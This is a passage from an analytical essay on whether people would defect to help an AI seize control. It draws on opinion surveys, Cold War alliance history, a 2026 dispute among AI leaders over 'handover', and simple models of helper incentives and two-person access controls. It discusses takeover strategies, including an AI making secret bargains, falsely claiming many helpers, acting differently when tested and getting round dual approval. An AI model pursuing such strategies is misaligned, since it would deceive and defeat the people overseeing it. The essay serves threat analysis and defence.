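
### What surveys have measured

Pollsters have asked people whether they trust AI, whether they use it and whether they want it to make decisions for them. These questions don't measure whether people would help an AI take control against other people's wishes.

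In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, while 8.4 percent wanted another person to. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. When asked to suppose that an AI made more accurate decisions than humans, 65.8 percent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence.

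In the same survey, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. This partly reflects a low opinion of politicians. In CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers rounds from March to August 2025, people trusted chatbots to act in their interests but did not trust the companies that make them. Only family doctors and public research institutions were trusted more than chatbots. People can trust a chatbot's or a doctor's judgement more than a politician's without wanting either to govern.

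CIP found its participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. These participants are probably friendlier to AI than most people. The 3.7 percent is also only about 40 respondents, and a few people in any online survey click answers without reading the questions.

Americans seem warier. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll that autumn, eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a survey of about 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Even so, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Even fewer people should be willing to side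 with an unfriendly AI than to live under a friendly one.

Emotional attachment is harder to interpret. CIP's index reports that two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support every month, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a bad day may feel nothing for it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Some of them will act on the feeling. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who said they had lost a friend protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These users sided with a chatbot against its maker, but only by complaining and threatening to cancel their subscriptions.

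People gave all these answers at a time when they did not think an AI was about to defeat them. The collapses of 1989 showed that opinions given in calm conditions poorly predict what people do once a side seems finished. Sympathy also leads to much less action than one might expect. In Malaya, up to a million sympathisers produced at most 8,000 guerrillas. If the 3.7 percent who would let an AI decide for them became active helpers at the same rate, they would be about 3 people in 10,000. This is only an illustration, but in a country of 300 million it would mean some 90,000 people, which is far short of a mass defection but could be enough for some purposes.

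### People who would welcome AI rule

A few people openly hope that AI will replace humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humans as "an intermediary step" on the way to machine successors. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Teslo has also overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she thinks this view is uncommon.

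She finds much more support for "handover", in which humanity survives but lets an AI direct its future. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that he would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community, a loosely defined group, supports handover.

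Someone who wants machines to replace humanity might knowingly help a misaligned AI. Alexander's condition rules that out, and many supporters of handover work to prevent a misaligned AI from taking power. They could still help one by mistake. Rendall and colleagues point out that leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. People who believed that such a system had passed every test might give it power they would otherwise have withheld. They would be loyal but deceived, so neither opinion polls nor appeals to loyalty would help to find them.

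Teslo also spoke to an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently powerless humanity. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but said he could see no alternative. His resigned attitude resembles the mood of a collapsing army more than Alexander's enthusiasm does, but he did not offer to help the AI against anyone.

### The quarrel of November 2026

AI leaders began arguing publicly about handing authority to AI on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, once it was safe. Supporters compared this with self-driving cars, which people ought to prefer once statistics show that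 they are safer than human drivers.

Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei had said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives and safety were at stake, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at rival companies argued against the view Mills had linked to Amodei. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

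Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused an AI governing society with an AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report, and Williams did not believe the denial. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

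In public, the leaders agreed more than the quarrel suggested. Castro notes that Altman, who had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", was saying much the same as Amodei. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But the public was increasingly hostile to AI, and Mills reports that some AI leaders feared talk of handover was making this worse. Executives would therefore have had good reason to deny favouring handover, whether or not they privately did.

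The dispute was about how much authority people should deliberately give to an AI they trust, and nobody in it proposed to help an AI seize power. It is therefore weak evidence about defection, but better evidence about whether people expect AI to win. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share this view because they think it "is inevitable", and do not necessarily think it is good. His lecture became an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which OpenAI published with a note that the views were his own.

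If Ball is right, some of the people closest to the technology resemble Kennan's Slovene priests, who petitioned for an outcome they hated because they thought it was inevitable. But Ball was arguing against the consensus, so he had some reason to make it sound widespread.

### Reasons to expect another overestimate

American officials underestimated how much people in Southeast Asia wanted to govern themselves. A government that had just escaped one foreign ruler had little desire for another. The surveys suggest that people feel much the same about AI. CIP found that at least 45 percent of every demographic group it measured agreed with the argument that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

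A visible attempt to take control would also provoke resistance. Walt's theory predicts the most balancing against a power that is strong, near, able to attack and openly aggressive, and an AI that had begun to seize control would be all of these to nearly everyone. It might avoid resistance by hiding its intentions, but then people wouldn't know it was likely to win and couldn't join it for that reason. The argument that many people would side with the AI therefore requires an AI visible enough to attract followers but not frightening enough to unite everyone else against it.

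Resistance could still come too late, as it did for Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it.

Several companies and countries run competing AI systems, whose goals may differ as much as Tito's and Stalin's did. People who speak of "the AI" winning treat these systems as one, much as officials who believed in the domino theory treated communism as a single force. But AI systems can also cooperate on a large scale. The Harvard Crimson mentions hundreds of OpenAI test agents that took part in a hacking incident in July 2026, and Shulman thought it would be very hard to stop AIs from communicating secretly.

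Analogies with conquest have the same weakness as analogies with Munich, because people remember the cases that turned out dramatically. Cortés's conquest of Mexico with local allies is better remembered than Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 march into Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived.

Some people who warn of threats also have something to gain from doing so. Rendall and colleagues make this point about the supposed race with China to build superintelligence, which American technology companies have done much to promote. They compare the companies to earlier groups that had inside knowledge and exaggerated foreign threats. Predictions that people would defect to an AI do not benefit anyone so obviously, and companies that sell AI have good reason to avoid the subject.

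Americans also feared that individuals would defect. When the Korean War ended in 1953, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with the communists, while more than 3,500 came home. Americans worried for years afterward about "brainwashing". Far more Chinese prisoners defected in the other direction. About two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 refused to return to communist China, some under pressure from fellow prisoners.

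### Where the Cold War record may not apply

Most countries that held firm in the Cold War had a powerful ally, and none thought the contest was over. A person facing a superintelligent AI might have neither advantage. The table applies Walt's three conditions for bandwagoning to Thailand, which resisted Vietnam, and to an individual at two stages of a conflict with an AI.

| | Thailand in 1979 | A person early in the conflict | A person late in the conflict |
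|---|---|---|---|
| Could resistance affect the outcome? | Yes | Very little alone, a lot if many resist | Hardly |
| Were there useful allies? | China and the United States | Governments, companies and AI systems under human control | Perhaps none |
| Did the outcome seem settled? | No | No | Yes |

Early in the conflict, the individual's position is much like Thailand's. Late in the conflict, it is worse than that of the Eastern European governments that joined Hitler in 1940, since they could hope that Britain or the Soviet Union would defeat him. The Cold War record is therefore most reassuring about the early stage. It provides very little evidence about how people would behave if they had nobody left to turn to, but by then their help might hardly matter to the AI.

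Individuals can also defect more easily than states. A government that changes alliances has to persuade ministers, generals and often a parliament, and it does so in public, while one person can decide quickly and in secret. The best Cold War comparison may be with spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb because he believed in communism. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of Soviet agents from 1985 because he wanted money. Neither man needed to expect a Soviet victory, and Ames began only a few years before the Soviet Union lost the Cold War.

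An AI that talks to millions of people could offer each of them a different bargain, whereas Hanoi could offer Thailand only one set of terms, which some Thais would like and others would hate. This makes individual defections more likely, but it may make a cascade less likely, because in a cascade people defect when they believe enough others have, and they can't see bargains made in secret. An AI might claim to have many helpers already, as the Taliban did when they told Afghan policemen that their commanders had surrendered, but people would have to believe it.

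Secret offers also carry a risk of exposure. Suppose 1 percent of the people who receive an offer would accept it, 20 percent would report it, and the rest would do nothing. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports the AI is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. An AI that wanted thousands of helpers would almost certainly reveal itself while looking for them. Such an AI is more dangerous if people do not report its offers or if nobody takes the reports seriously.

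### What a helper could expect in return

A person who thinks only of their own interests will compare the reward for helping with the punishment if the AI loses. Let *w* be the chance that the AI wins, *k* the chance that it keeps its promise, *G* the gain from a kept promise and *P* the punishment for having helped a loser. Helping pays if:

*w* × *k* × *G* > (1 − *w*) × *P*

The table sets both *G* and *P* at 100.

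| Chance that the AI wins | Chance that it keeps its promise | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 15 | 50 | No |
| 80% | 30% | 24 | 20 | Yes |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 20 | No |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 5 | Yes |

The strongest part of the argument for a cascade is that even a very doubtful promise can be worth accepting when the AI is nearly certain to win. But *G* is the difference between how the AI would treat its helpers and how it would treat everyone else, so nobody gains by helping an AI that would look after everybody or kill everybody. The argument works only for an AI that would reward its helpers and neglect or harm other people. The formula also leaves out conscience, which keeps many people from betraying their own side whatever they are offered.

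Whether an AI would keep its promises depends on what it still needs afterwards. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) asks when an AI that does not care about people would trade with them rather than steal from them. In the paper's basic model, the AI wants zinc, which people own. It gains most by stealing the zinc without being punished, less by trading for it, and least by stealing it and being punished. The AI therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft.

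Thompson then considers cases where people have less power. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less to keep them from leaving. If they cannot leave, a patient AI still lets them keep some of what they produce, because ruined people would produce nothing for it to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and it may have to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

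This is more hopeful for people who keep producing something than for those who help once, for example by letting an AI into a system, and then have nothing more to offer. Thompson's argument also depends on the AI wanting what people make. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect machines to become better than people at almost every kind of work. If so, a patient AI would have little reason to keep its human producers prosperous.

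An AI could avoid the problem by paying helpers first, since they would not have to trust it to pay later. Shulman noted that some of what it might offer a government would have immediate benefits that the government could check. While an AI still needed more helpers, it would also have a reason to treat its existing ones well, if others could see how it treated them.

Promises about life after the AI's victory are much less believable. Shulman himself said it would be hard to know whether an AI's promise of good treatment was true. Afghan soldiers could see that the men who surrendered before them had come home alive, but nobody has seen how an AI treats people once it no longer needs them. Governments break promises too, as South Vietnam's generals complained in 1975, but people can judge them by their record.

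### How many helpers would matter

The number of people willing to side with an AI may matter less than the number it would need. Shulman argued that an AI able to make its allies stronger would need fewer of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument about human leaders in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and these subordinates can refuse. If AI systems loyal to a small group could do this work, the group could take over a country without much human support. The East German regime fell partly because police in Leipzig did not shoot protesters in 1989, but a force of machines might contain nobody who could make that choice.

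Davidson and his co-authors wrote about people using AI to take power, while Shulman discussed an AI using people. In both cases, the loyalty of most of the population offers less protection than it used to. A few people in the right positions could matter more than millions of sympathisers, as Fuchs and Ames did.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would help an AI if given the chance. The table shows how likely a critical system is to have a willing helper among the people with access to it, both when one person can act alone and when the system requires two people who work in fixed pairs.

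| People with access | One person can act alone | Two people must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |

The share of willing people is the same throughout, so nearly all the difference in risk comes from the design of the system. These figures assume that colleagues decide independently. The risk is higher if people with similar views work together, or if a common shock, such as the news that an AI has escaped control, changes many minds at once. Requiring two approvals also helps little if an AI gives one of them. The Straits Times reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September 2026. An AI that already does most of the work in a sensitive place may not need a human to give it access.

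Polls of the general public are little help in judging the greatest danger, because the people with access to the most powerful systems work at a few companies. According to Williams, support for handover is even more common there than in the wider AI safety community. Most of these insiders presumably want a safe and lawful handover, if they want one at all. But their opinions matter far more to this question than those of 2,000 typical Americans, and pollsters know much less about the insiders' views.

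An AI might gain control without anyone defecting to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence through many ordinary decisions, without any coordinated attempt to seize power. A company replaces its staff because machines are cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less and has less reason to listen to them. The companies that profit from AI use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

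This is also a cascade, because each decision puts pressure on the next person or company, but nobody changes sides, so it is closer to accommodation than to defection. People might never have a visible enemy to unite against. CIP's ninth survey gives some reason for concern. Very few people wanted an AI to make decisions for them, but 26.6 percent would let one represent their arguments, and a third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting. People who would refuse to surrender control all at once might still give it up gradually for convenience.

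### Whether warnings could encourage defection

A warning that many people would side with an AI may make them more likely to do so, because it raises their estimate of the AI's chance of winning and of how many others will help it. Ghazali Shafie understood this in 1975, when he announced that the domino theory had no relevance to Southeast Asia. Ball's objection to the silent consensus is similar, since people who think an outcome is inevitable have little reason to work against it.

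An experiment on petty theft suggests that the wording of a warning matters. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossil wood. People stole nearly 8 percent of the pieces the researchers had marked when a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2 percent when it only asked them not to take any. Stealing fossil wood is much less serious than betraying humanity, but in both cases people may look to others to learn what is normal.

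Staying silent about a danger can also do harm. Western European governments armed and allied after the Prague coup because they could see the danger, and the CIA's reassuring 1967 paper did no good because it was kept in a sealed envelope. A company cannot protect a system against disloyal or deceived employees if nobody will mention the possibility. But it can require two people to approve a dangerous action, and explain why, without predicting that many people are about to change sides.
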